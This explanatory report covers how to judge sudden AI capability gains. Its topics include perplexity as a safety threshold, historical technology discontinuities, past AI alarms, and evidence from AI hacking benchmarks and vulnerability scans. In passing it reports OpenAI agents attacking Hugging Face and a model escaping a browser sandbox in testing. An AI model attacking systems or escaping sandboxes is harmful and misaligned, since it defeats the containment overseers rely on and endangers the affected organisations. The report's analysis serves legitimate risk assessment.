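*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, models performed no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, and smoother scoring did not remove the effect. So some sudden gains come from how the tasks are scored, and others may be real. For safety, it matters more whether anyone could have foreseen the gain, and a smooth curve drawn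 afterward does not show that they could.

### When the tests run out

A trend line depends on the tests behind it, and the hardest tests now give the least precise results. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR puts Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon only at "at least 16 hours", which cannot show how far the model was ahead of the trend.

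The tasks also tend to be more clear-cut than ordinary work, because a computer has to grade each answer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argued that charts of time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He relied largely on OpenAI's measurements of its own staff's work, and argued that the gap between those measurements and the forecasts was widening.

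OpenAI's figures support him on the level of ability. In October, its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to *Research acceleration* (2026). These rates fall well short of a 50% horizon of 16 hours, although OpenAI estimated the human times and used different tasks. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

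The same figures offer less support for Naam's view of the speed of progress. In March, agents had completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones. By October, they completed more than 23% of the longer tasks, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time had more than doubled in seven months. Naam's claim of slower growth was about tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, which are much shorter. Both can be true, because reliability may improve more slowly than the ability to succeed occasionally.

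### Perplexity as a common measure

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that does not depend on a set of tasks. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining, and only later teach it to follow instructions and reason through problems. Perplexity measures how well the pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. Developers usually report its logarithm, which is the average of the negative log probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

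log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all the tokens before it)

A lower score is better, and zero would mean perfect prediction. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, a score of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code. A model with that score predicts as well, on average, as one that has narrowed each token down to 2.7 equally likely options. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. OpenAI's models became strikingly good at hacking and mathematics once their scores fell below 0.8, and one that scored about 0.76, equivalent to 2.1 options, began solving open mathematical problems that some of the company's researchers had long worked on.

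Pachocki expected further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but said he did not know what they would be. He wanted developers to agree on how to test models in that range and to set a limit that none would cross until they met a stated safety goal. One such goal might be a better way of monitoring AI behaviour than reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that he did not name a first limit or a date.

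Perplexity has some advantages over benchmarks. OpenAI has tracked it through every generation since GPT-3.5, whereas the tests researchers used for GPT-3 were largely saturated by GPT-4. Developers also know a model's perplexity before they know what it can do, so if it improves by an unusually large amount, they could look for new abilities before anyone uses the model. OpenAI's perplexity scores improved much faster in 2026 than before. Pachocki attributed this mostly to earlier research and investment in computing power, but said AI had already made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. He thought AI could produce a rush of discoveries about pretraining as early as 2027.

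However, perplexity leaves out too much to be a good measure of how far a model is ahead of trend. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the proposal in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score, although almost three years separate them and GPT-5.2 is far more capable. OpenAI made most of that progress after pretraining, especially by teaching models to reason, and perplexity barely reflects it. Pachocki listed this weakness himself.

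In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress isn't reflected in perplexity. He measured the perplexity of the pretrained models behind 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He then fitted an equation that predicted each finished model's score on Epoch's index from that perplexity and the model's release date. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the usual progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) continued without any improvement in perplexity.

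If the result carries over to the leading closed models, a strict limit on perplexity would roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that it would carry over. The real slowdown might also be smaller, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models. Halving the pace could still be worthwhile, but regulators could not assume that a model is safe just because it complies with the limit.

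Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because they split text into tokens differently and learn from different data. Microsoft avoided the problem once by measuring its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's own test text, split into tokens the same way. MAI-2 scored 0.819, close to the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that companies report the error per byte of text, which does not depend on how a model splits the text. They would still need to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

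The researcher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's graph was partly an artefact of using scores from computer code. Recent models have trained more heavily on code, so they might predict it better without being more capable in general. Ivanov found that in open models, perplexity on code closely tracked perplexity on web pages and other text, which makes this less of a worry. Companies might also evade a limit by deliberately worsening their scores. He gave the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model.

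It is also unclear how much lower perplexity contributes to new skills. Mowshowitz noted that almost everything about these models improves over time, so a model can reach a low score and gain a new skill without one causing the other. Even if better prediction does produce the skills, developers can't tell from the score which ones will come next. Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A limit at 0.70 would therefore differ from a capability threshold, which is based on an ability that would cause a specific harm. Developers could use perplexity to decide when to test a model more thoroughly, but they would still need those tests to find out whether it is dangerous.

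## How often technologies jump, and how earlier alarms turned out

A claim that a new AI model has leapt ahead is easier to believe if technologies often gain decades of progress at once. A new alarm deserves less trust if most alarms about earlier models came to nothing. One record can't replace the other, because leaps don't always cause harm and even a model that is exactly on trend can be dangerous.

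### Ten leaps of more than a century

The research group AI Impacts spent several years looking for sudden leaps in technology, hoping to learn how likely AI was to make one. It calls such a leap a discontinuity, a single advance worth many years of progress at the previous rate. The researchers started with about ninety suggestions, which they gathered by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching online for graphs with abrupt rises (AI Impacts, 2019).

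For each case they investigated, they chose something to measure, such as the pounds of cotton a worker could clean of seeds in a day, and collected records of it over time. They judged whether past progress had been closer to a straight line or to exponential growth, and then calculated how early each new record had arrived:

size of jump in years = (new record − previous record) / (past progress per year) − years between the two records

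Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and has now reached 800. At the old rate, the increase would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. For exponential growth, the same calculation works with the logarithms of the records. A researcher also judged whether each jump was a clear break from the past, since a surprising record means little if the earlier ones were sparse or erratic.

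AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers 38 trends. Twenty of them had at least one jump of more than ten years' worth of progress. Ten events clearly produced jumps of more than a century's worth, and 12 of the trends (32%) had at least one such jump.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
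| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
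| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

Clear jumps of more than a century made up only 1.4% of new records in the average trend, but 14% of its total progress. They also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) counted 15 trends with sharp changes in that rate, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. If the pattern is real, a jump is a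 reason to expect more fast progress, which would support the fear that the next gain after Claude Mythos Preview would arrive before the defences did. Grace had examined the pattern only quickly, and thought someone should check it before relying on it.

Neither of the two AI trends contained a ten-year jump. Chess programs' ratings rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a rating four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an important image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend, and that trend was based on two years of results.

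AI Impacts counted much larger jumps than the one people debated in April 2026. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend at developing exploits, with 13 months at the top of the range. To count as even a moderate discontinuity, a model would have to be at least ten years ahead. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, ten years is 30 doublings, so the model would need a time horizon about a billion times longer than the trend predicted. The investigation is useful to people who wonder whether AI might suddenly far surpass human ability, but they can't infer from it how often a model gets half a year ahead.

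### Why the true rate is probably lower

AI Impacts went looking for trends with jumps, so its 32% is not an average for all technologies. The group describes its figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The bound is not quite strict, because the researchers examined some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. Grace came to think large jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not very common. This was partly because the team had found many where it was not especially looking for them.

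The researcher Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He read about each one, usually on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had made a sudden leap, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the leaps big, which is 24% of the list. Since AI Impacts applied a stricter test, he assumed that only a third of those 12 would pass it. That left 4 in 50, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%.

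Sempere also estimated that technologies took an average of 88 years to make their first big leap, counting from 1750 or from the technology's start if that was later. He therefore put the yearly chance of a leap at about 1% for a technology that leaps at some point, and about 0.1% for one about which nothing else is known. For AI, he raised the estimates to a 30% chance of a large, clear leap at some point and, if one does happen, a 2% chance each year, but he admitted that he had no principled way of making the adjustment.

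A member of the AI Impacts project replied that the estimate seemed reasonable but might be too high. The 32% is the share of strong candidates in which AI Impacts found a large, clear leap, whereas Sempere had roughly done the earlier step of picking strong candidates from technologies in general. A rough check is possible because AI Impacts had investigated seven of the 12 technologies that he thought had plausibly made a big leap. It had found a large, clear leap in three of the seven. At that rate, about 5 of his 12 would qualify, which is close to his rounded figure of 10%.

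The main reason for a lower estimate was that some entries on the list were whole fields, such as robotics. A field with dozens of technologies is more likely to contain a leap than any single technology is to make one, so the base rate for a single technology could be much lower than 10%. Sempere answered that the overlap was too small to settle the matter, and that broad and narrow entries on his list had made big leaps equally often, 24% of the time.

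In a separate exchange about the same list, another researcher accepted 24% as a reasonable estimate of the chance that a field has a big leap at some point in its history. He thought it was much too high for a leap at one particular moment, such as when AI first matches human intelligence. He also expected fewer leaps in fields where many people are already working hard, because they will have found most of the easy improvements. That lowers the estimate further for AI, which has attracted a great deal of effort and money. The chance that any single new model makes a big leap is lower again, since a field may produce many models in a year.

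### Why progress sometimes leaps

Base rates are cruder than explanations, and AI Impacts could explain some of the largest jumps it found. Over the thousand or so years before 1945, explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) points out that nuclear energy is typically about a hundred thousand times greater by mass. Almost nothing lies between the two, so the first weapons to use nuclear energy were bound to be more powerful than any chemical explosive.

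Even this jump depends on the measure. An early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to build, in 2014 dollars, or about $111,000 including the Manhattan Project. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but the first nuclear weapons were not clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar.

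A leap like this can't be predicted from the trend in the old technology. Whether AI could make one depends partly on whether general intelligence is a different kind of thing from what current models do. The researcher who thought Sempere's figure was too high for AI was unconvinced that it is, and saw this as one of his main disagreements with people who expect a sudden leap.

The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped when aircraft gained enough range to make the trip. Passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across non-stop in 1919, in about 16 hours. They averaged 106 knots, around four times the speed of the record-holding liner, and AI Impacts put the jump at 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Yet aircraft had been improving gradually since 1903. Grace calculated that if the Wright brothers' first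 aeroplane could have crossed the ocean at its top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, but it could fly just a few hundred feet. By the time aircraft could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required, they had been getting faster for 16 years, and all of that progress entered the record at once.

The first intercontinental ballistic missile was a similar jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it starts extremely fast. Grace thought that people who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump. Similarly, people could have predicted that a model would soon finish AISI's 32-step cyber range, because models were completing more and more of the steps.

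AI Impacts treats abilities that start from zero separately. Under its formula, the first success at something nobody could do before is an infinitely large jump, and every ability that starts from zero presumably has one. Mythos Preview's first completed run of AISI's cyber range was such a success. It was important news about what models could do, but a first success is not in itself evidence that progress has sped up.

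The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, shows how much can depend on the curve that someone draws through the past. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Since AI Impacts had no complete record of ship sizes, it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest battleships. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*, the lead comes to 416 years by cargo capacity and 407 by weight if ships had been growing exponentially. But the capacity of the battleships also fits a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply until it reaches infinity at a fixed date:

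tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants chosen to fit the records. On this curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years ahead by capacity and 13 by weight. These are about the largest leads the curves allow, because the capacity curve predicts ships of unlimited size by about 1869, so a ship in 1858 could be at most about 11 years ahead of it. The hyperbola fits the earlier records well, and a forecaster in 1858 could have defended a lead of either 400 years or 11. As a forecast, though, the hyperbola was absurd, and more than forty years passed before anyone built a longer ship.

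Grace's impression was that the inventions people regard as important and those that made measurable jumps overlapped only loosely. The steamship *Great Eastern* was a jump in size, but its owners never filled its holds, ran it at a loss and sold it, and its new owners used it to lay telegraph cable. Penicillin made syphilis far less unpleasant to treat, but AI Impacts found no drop in American deaths from the disease equal to ten years of earlier progress. For short messages, the first transatlantic telegraph was a jump equal to two thousand years of earlier progress, yet it was so slow that a ship would have delivered a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner.

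One critic of this research thought that asking whether progress was continuous was nearly useless for judging risk, because with enough hindsight a researcher can find a smooth curve behind almost anything. The critic suggested asking instead whether the change was sudden for the people it affected. European shipbuilders saw their ships improve gradually, but the Aztecs encountered the improved ships all at once. Steady AI progress can likewise be sudden for hospitals and power companies that do not follow benchmarks. The steady trend helps them only if someone who has followed it warns them in time.

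### GPT-2, the model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI tried to give such a warning in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described how people might misuse such systems to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI released a much smaller version and withheld the full model, its training data and its training code. Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of the seven people who signed the announcement.

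OpenAI's claims were more modest than the headlines. It called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment, was not sure it was right, and knew that other researchers could reproduce the model. Even on familiar subjects, GPT-2 wrote a reasonable passage only about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described news coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release".

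Researchers immediately argued about the decision. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that fake media had never been easier to make and people had never relied more on social media for the truth.

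OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the process, argued that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face also decided not to release a large model based on GPT-2, and the researchers who built a similar model called GROVER held back its largest versions. But *How to Share Dangerous AI* noted that by August, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model.

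When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had not seen anyone do so outside research. It added that it could not know of every threat. OpenAI had also learned that people found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest version's, rating them 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10 in a survey by Cornell University researchers.

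The abuses on OpenAI's list appeared once models were much better. In 2024, the company said it had disrupted several covert influence campaigns that used its newer models to write posts and articles, though the campaigns did not seem to have reached much larger audiences as a result. The fear that GPT-2 itself would cause serious harm looks like a false alarm, but the broader prediction that people would use text generators for propaganda and spam was right, though several years early.

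### The letter that asked for a pause

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It warned that developers were racing to build systems they could not understand, predict or reliably control, and raised the prospect of mass propaganda, the automation of jobs, and humans losing control of civilisation. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

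Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. Some researchers who study the harms of existing AI systems objected that the letter distracted people from those harms by dwelling on hypothetical ones.

No major laboratory announced a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. Governments became more active that autumn. President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report on their largest training runs, and Britain hosted a summit on AI safety and founded the body now called AISI. The letter may have encouraged them, but so did ChatGPT's popularity and warnings from many other people.

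The six months ended without a catastrophe. That is weak evidence against the letter, because it warned about systems more powerful than GPT-4, and nobody released one that was clearly more powerful until 2024. The letter also gave no date by which anything would go wrong. Some of the signatories' fears look more reasonable now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face, but that happened more than three years later. The letter came too early if Amodei is right that a slowdown made little sense in 2023. The signatories could answer that an agreement made then would have been in place by the time developers needed it.

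### DeepSeek R1 and the "Sputnik moment"

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests, and let anyone download it. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that surprised the United States in 1957. President Trump described it as a wake-up call for American industry.

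Many people claimed with alarm that China had caught up with the United States and had spent almost nothing to do it. DeepSeek had said that training V3, the model R1 was built on, cost under $6 million. Investors reasoned that developers would need far fewer expensive chips, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Several governments soon banned DeepSeek's app from official devices.

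The cost was less surprising than it seemed. DeepSeek's figure covered only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments. Amodei argued at the time that the price of a given level of ability had been falling several-fold every year, and that V3 was roughly on that trend. He thought it notable that a Chinese company had reached that point first, but he did not consider the model a breakthrough in cost.

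Nvidia recovered its losses within months, and in July 2025 it became the first company worth $4 trillion, because developers used cheaper methods to build more capable models rather than to cut their chip purchases. American companies also stayed ahead, and in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record on Epoch AI's index. But the alarm was partly right about the gap between the leaders and everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that open models were still only months behind the best closed ones in 2026.

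The original Sputnik alarm was also only partly right. The rocket that launched the satellite was a version of the R-7, the missile in AI Impacts' table, so the jump in technology was real. American politicians went on to warn of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but they were wrong about which country was ahead. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles.

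### When the harm does not arrive

When a harm that people warned about has not occurred, the warning may have been wrong, people may have prevented the harm by acting on the warning, or the harm may still be coming. A successful precaution is especially hard to recognise because it prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed.

One way to tell these apart is to look at cases where nobody took the precaution. Five groups had copied GPT-2 within months, and anyone could download it from November 2019, but the abuses OpenAI listed did not become a serious problem until much better models existed. The delay probably prevented little, although it let researchers study the model and practice a cautious release. No laboratory paused after the 2023 letter, so a pause cannot explain why nothing terrible happened.

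The alarm over DeepSeek is harder to judge, because American companies may have kept their lead partly through a precaution their government had taken years earlier. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the shortage of these chips was a bigger problem for his company than money.

None of the three alarms was soon followed by the worst outcome people feared, but three cases are too few to show that such alarms are nearly always false. If one alarm in five were right, and each were independent of the others, three in a row would be wrong 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time. If one in twenty were right, this would happen 86% of the time. The record is consistent with both rates. It is serious evidence only against the idea that most alarms are right, since even if half were right, three in a row would be wrong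 just 12.5% of the time.

Even this calculation treats the cases as more alike than they are. OpenAI worried about misuse of its own model, the letter's signatories worried about models that did not yet exist, and investors worried about the price of chips. These episodes are also famous, so they are not a fair sample of all warnings. Including developers' formal declarations that a model might have crossed a threshold would enlarge the sample, but most of those were precautionary and did not predict any particular harm.

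A list of alarms also omits cases where a model caused harm that nobody had warned about. Without those cases, the three episodes cannot show whether observers were too nervous or were bad at judging models, missing real dangers as well as raising false alarms. None of the episodes involved an ability that outsiders could check as directly as a working exploit. Attackers' use of AI after April 2026 is therefore better evidence about Mythos Preview than anything that followed GPT-2.

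## From test scores to harm in the world

A high score on a test of hacking or biology is a sign of danger only if four other conditions hold. The test has to resemble the real task closely enough that a model that passes could also do the task. The ability has to add to what people can already do with existing tools. Attackers have to be able to get the model, and defenders have to fall behind them. If any of these conditions fails, a large gain in capability may cause little harm.

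### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which a model increases the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies already allow. The paper is about open models, but the definition works for any model once the analyst specifies what the model is being compared with.

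The method has six steps. The analyst first describes the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The analyst then works out how much risk exists without the model and which defences already limit it. The last three steps are to look for evidence that the model adds risk, assess how easily people could defend against that added risk, and state the assumptions behind the answer.

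Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. A study showing that a language model gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, for example, does not establish marginal risk if the same information is on the internet. They did find a marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image models that users could adapt to depict a specific person made it much easier for people without special skills, and existing defences were weak.

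How defenders respond can matter as much as the model. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into hospitals and 2% succeed, which is 20 break-ins. A new model lets them make 1,500 attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, which is 45 break-ins, so the marginal risk is 25 break-ins a year. If the hospitals use the same model to fix their security flaws and bring the success rate down to 1.5%, criminals succeed 22 or 23 times, and the marginal risk is only two or three, even though the model's test scores are the same.

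In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had fuzzers and similar tools, and defenders could use language models too. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Project Glasswing was an attempt to preserve defenders' better access for a few more months. Claude Mythos Preview cast doubt on the assumption about balance.

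### What the hacking tests leave out

AISI acknowledged that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert. On a real network, a careless early step could get an attacker locked out. In the tests, the model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker has to gain first.

These omissions matter less for some targets than for others. Anthropic's system card, which *How good is Mythos?* quotes, described the ranges as containing weaknesses common in real networks, such as outdated software and reused login details. A small clinic with no security staff may look much like the simulation, while a large bank does not. The result therefore only weakly supports the claim, made by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and disputed by *How good is Mythos?*, that Mythos Preview could "break into almost any computer on Earth". It is better evidence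 of danger to organisations whose networks nobody monitors. AISI planned to build ranges with active defences, partly because undefended ones would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart.

Only one benchmark in Epoch AI's hacking index, Microsoft's, is explicitly about defence, and the exploit benchmarks cover only part of an attack. ExploitGym and ExploitBench both give the model a description of the flaw it has to exploit. ExploitGym runs with standard security protections off. ExploitBench leaves them on, but a model can get full marks without escaping the browser's sandbox. The seven-month lead that Epoch AI found is therefore mostly in one stage of an attack, under conditions that favour the attacker. OpenAI's experts filled part of this gap in testing in August, when they gave GPT-6 Astra a hardened browser and it escaped the sandbox.

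On tests that require a whole operation, models still failed more often than they succeeded. The security lab Irregular runs a benchmark, CyScenarioBench, that counts a run as a success only if the model completes it from start to finish. According to scores Epoch AI collected, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%. An attacker who can try many targets may accept such a success rate, but a defender may notice some of the failed attempts.

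### Small models and the flaws Anthropic publicised

If cheaper models could already do what Mythos Preview did, its marginal risk was small however well it scored. The best-known evidence that they could is an experiment with small models by the security company AISLE, which Newport and other critics had cited. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* divided the work into scanning a large codebase, recognising a flaw, filtering out false alarms, writing a fix and, for attackers, building an exploit. It argued that these tasks need very different amounts of intelligence, and that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it operates such a system, with which it had reported more than 180 confirmed flaws.

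Fort tested eight small or cheap models on a flaw that Anthropic had showcased, a 17-year-old bug in the operating system FreeBSD. He gave each model only the function that contained the flaw, told it the function handled data arriving from the network, and asked for a security assessment. The models had no tools and gave one response each. All eight, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, found the flaw.

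The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One small open model worked out the whole chain of reasoning behind it, and another came close. A third, which had rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, classified the OpenBSD code as safe. Fort took this as evidence that skill at security is "jagged", meaning a model can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that AISLE had picked out the right code for its models and given them hints about what to look for. Fort had acknowledged that his prompt had probably encouraged the models to report something, and that the test did not show that small models could find and exploit the flaw on their own.

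A reader then exposed a more serious weakness by giving one of the models the corrected FreeBSD code, which the model still called vulnerable. Fort ran six models three times on each version. They found the flaw in the old code every time, but they also reported a flaw in the corrected code in 12 of 18 runs. Only one model was right in every run.

A false-alarm rate like that would make a broad search useless. If ten of a program's 10,000 functions have serious flaws, a model that flags all ten and two-thirds of the rest produces 6,670 warnings, of which one in 667 is real. The rate is probably much lower for ordinary code, which resembles flawed code less closely than a corrected function does. But even a 5% rate would produce about 500 false alarms alongside the ten real flaws. Someone has to sort through these warnings, which is why Fort stressed the surrounding system. It is also why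 Mythos Preview's lower rate of false alarms was a practical advance, even if earlier models could spot the same bugs.

AISLE's follow-up, *System Over Model*, reported that a simple program built around small models could scan an entire codebase without being told where to look. The program found the FreeBSD flaw again, along with new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This answers much of the objection that the models had been given help, at least for the flaw that every model had found easy. AISLE did not claim to have matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. Fort had asked the models how they would get around a practical obstacle to exploiting the FreeBSD flaw, and none arrived at Mythos Preview's solution. Several proposed plausible alternatives, but he did not run them.

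The safety implications of AISLE's results depend on the baseline. Compared with the models available in March 2026, Mythos Preview probably added little to an attacker's ability to find flaws and much more to the ability to exploit them. Compared with the tools of 2021, which OpenAI uses as its baseline, AI as a whole had added a great deal to both. AISLE's results are still a reason for concern, because if cheap open models can find serious flaws, attackers already have that ability and no developer can take it away.

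### What the scans of curl found

curl, the data-transfer program in which Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw, runs on billions of devices, so a serious flaw in it would be valuable to attackers. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and described the result in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), never used the model himself. The Linux Foundation had offered him access, which did not come through, and in the end someone who already had access ran the scan and sent him the results on 6 May.

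The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of code. After several hours of review, curl's security team agreed with one. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation explained, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs without security implications, and hardly any of those were false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing. He saw no sign that it found more advanced flaws than earlier AI tools had.

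Over the previous eight to ten months, scanners from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had already led to between two and three hundred bug fixes in curl, and probably a dozen or more of the bugs were real vulnerabilities. Stenberg acknowledged that these first tools had found the easy bugs, and that Mythos Preview might do better on other programs. His result is good evidence that the model was not far ahead of its predecessors at finding flaws in code they had already searched. It provides almost no evidence about exploits, because the scan searched for flaws.

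One scan also misses many flaws. After the Mythos scan, people in a community effort found 18 vulnerabilities in curl, four of medium severity and 14 of low, which a later release fixed. One had been in the program for 25 years, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. In the autumn, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced fixes for another 22 flaws, including curl's first of high severity since 2023. Stenberg brought the release forward because of that flaw, but did not say who or what had found it.

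In November, curl received results from OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source programs. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the service had reported 45 vulnerabilities. curl's maintainers accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and the last report had the problem backwards. Its proposed fix would have introduced the weakness it warned about. The 11% acceptance rate is not directly comparable with those of earlier scans because the maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Most of the reports still identified real flaws in the code but overstated their seriousness.

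### Why published flaws rose so sharply

curl is a single program, and a hard one to find flaws in. The 21 organisations that Epoch AI followed, all of which had used Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, published about 2.4 times as many serious flaws as usual in April and 3.6 times as many in May.

Spending on the search had risen at the same time. The number of flaws an organisation finds can be written as

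flaws found = money spent on searching × flaws found per dollar.

A better model finds more flaws per dollar, but Project Glasswing's usage credits and OpenAI's Daybreak programme for defenders also increased the amount spent on searching. An organisation that spent 3.6 times as much on searching with an older model, and found as many flaws per dollar as before, would have produced the same figure for May. It would probably have had to spend even more, because the easy flaws run out. The count alone doesn't show how much the better model and the extra spending each contributed. A fair test would give the old and new models the same budget and the same code.

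Publication delays also make the monthly counts harder to interpret. Organisations usually publish a flaw some time after they find it, so they may have found some of the flaws published in April before they had the model, and the counts for later months probably include flaws the model found in the spring. Epoch AI expected the number to keep growing for this reason.

The partners' accounts suggest that the model contributed something. Mozilla rated it as highly as elite security researchers, although it did not uncover new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that the latest models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Both Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare noticed that Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into a serious attack, which matters because defenders often leave minor bugs for later. But these companies were partners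 in a publicised project, and their statements are not controlled comparisons.

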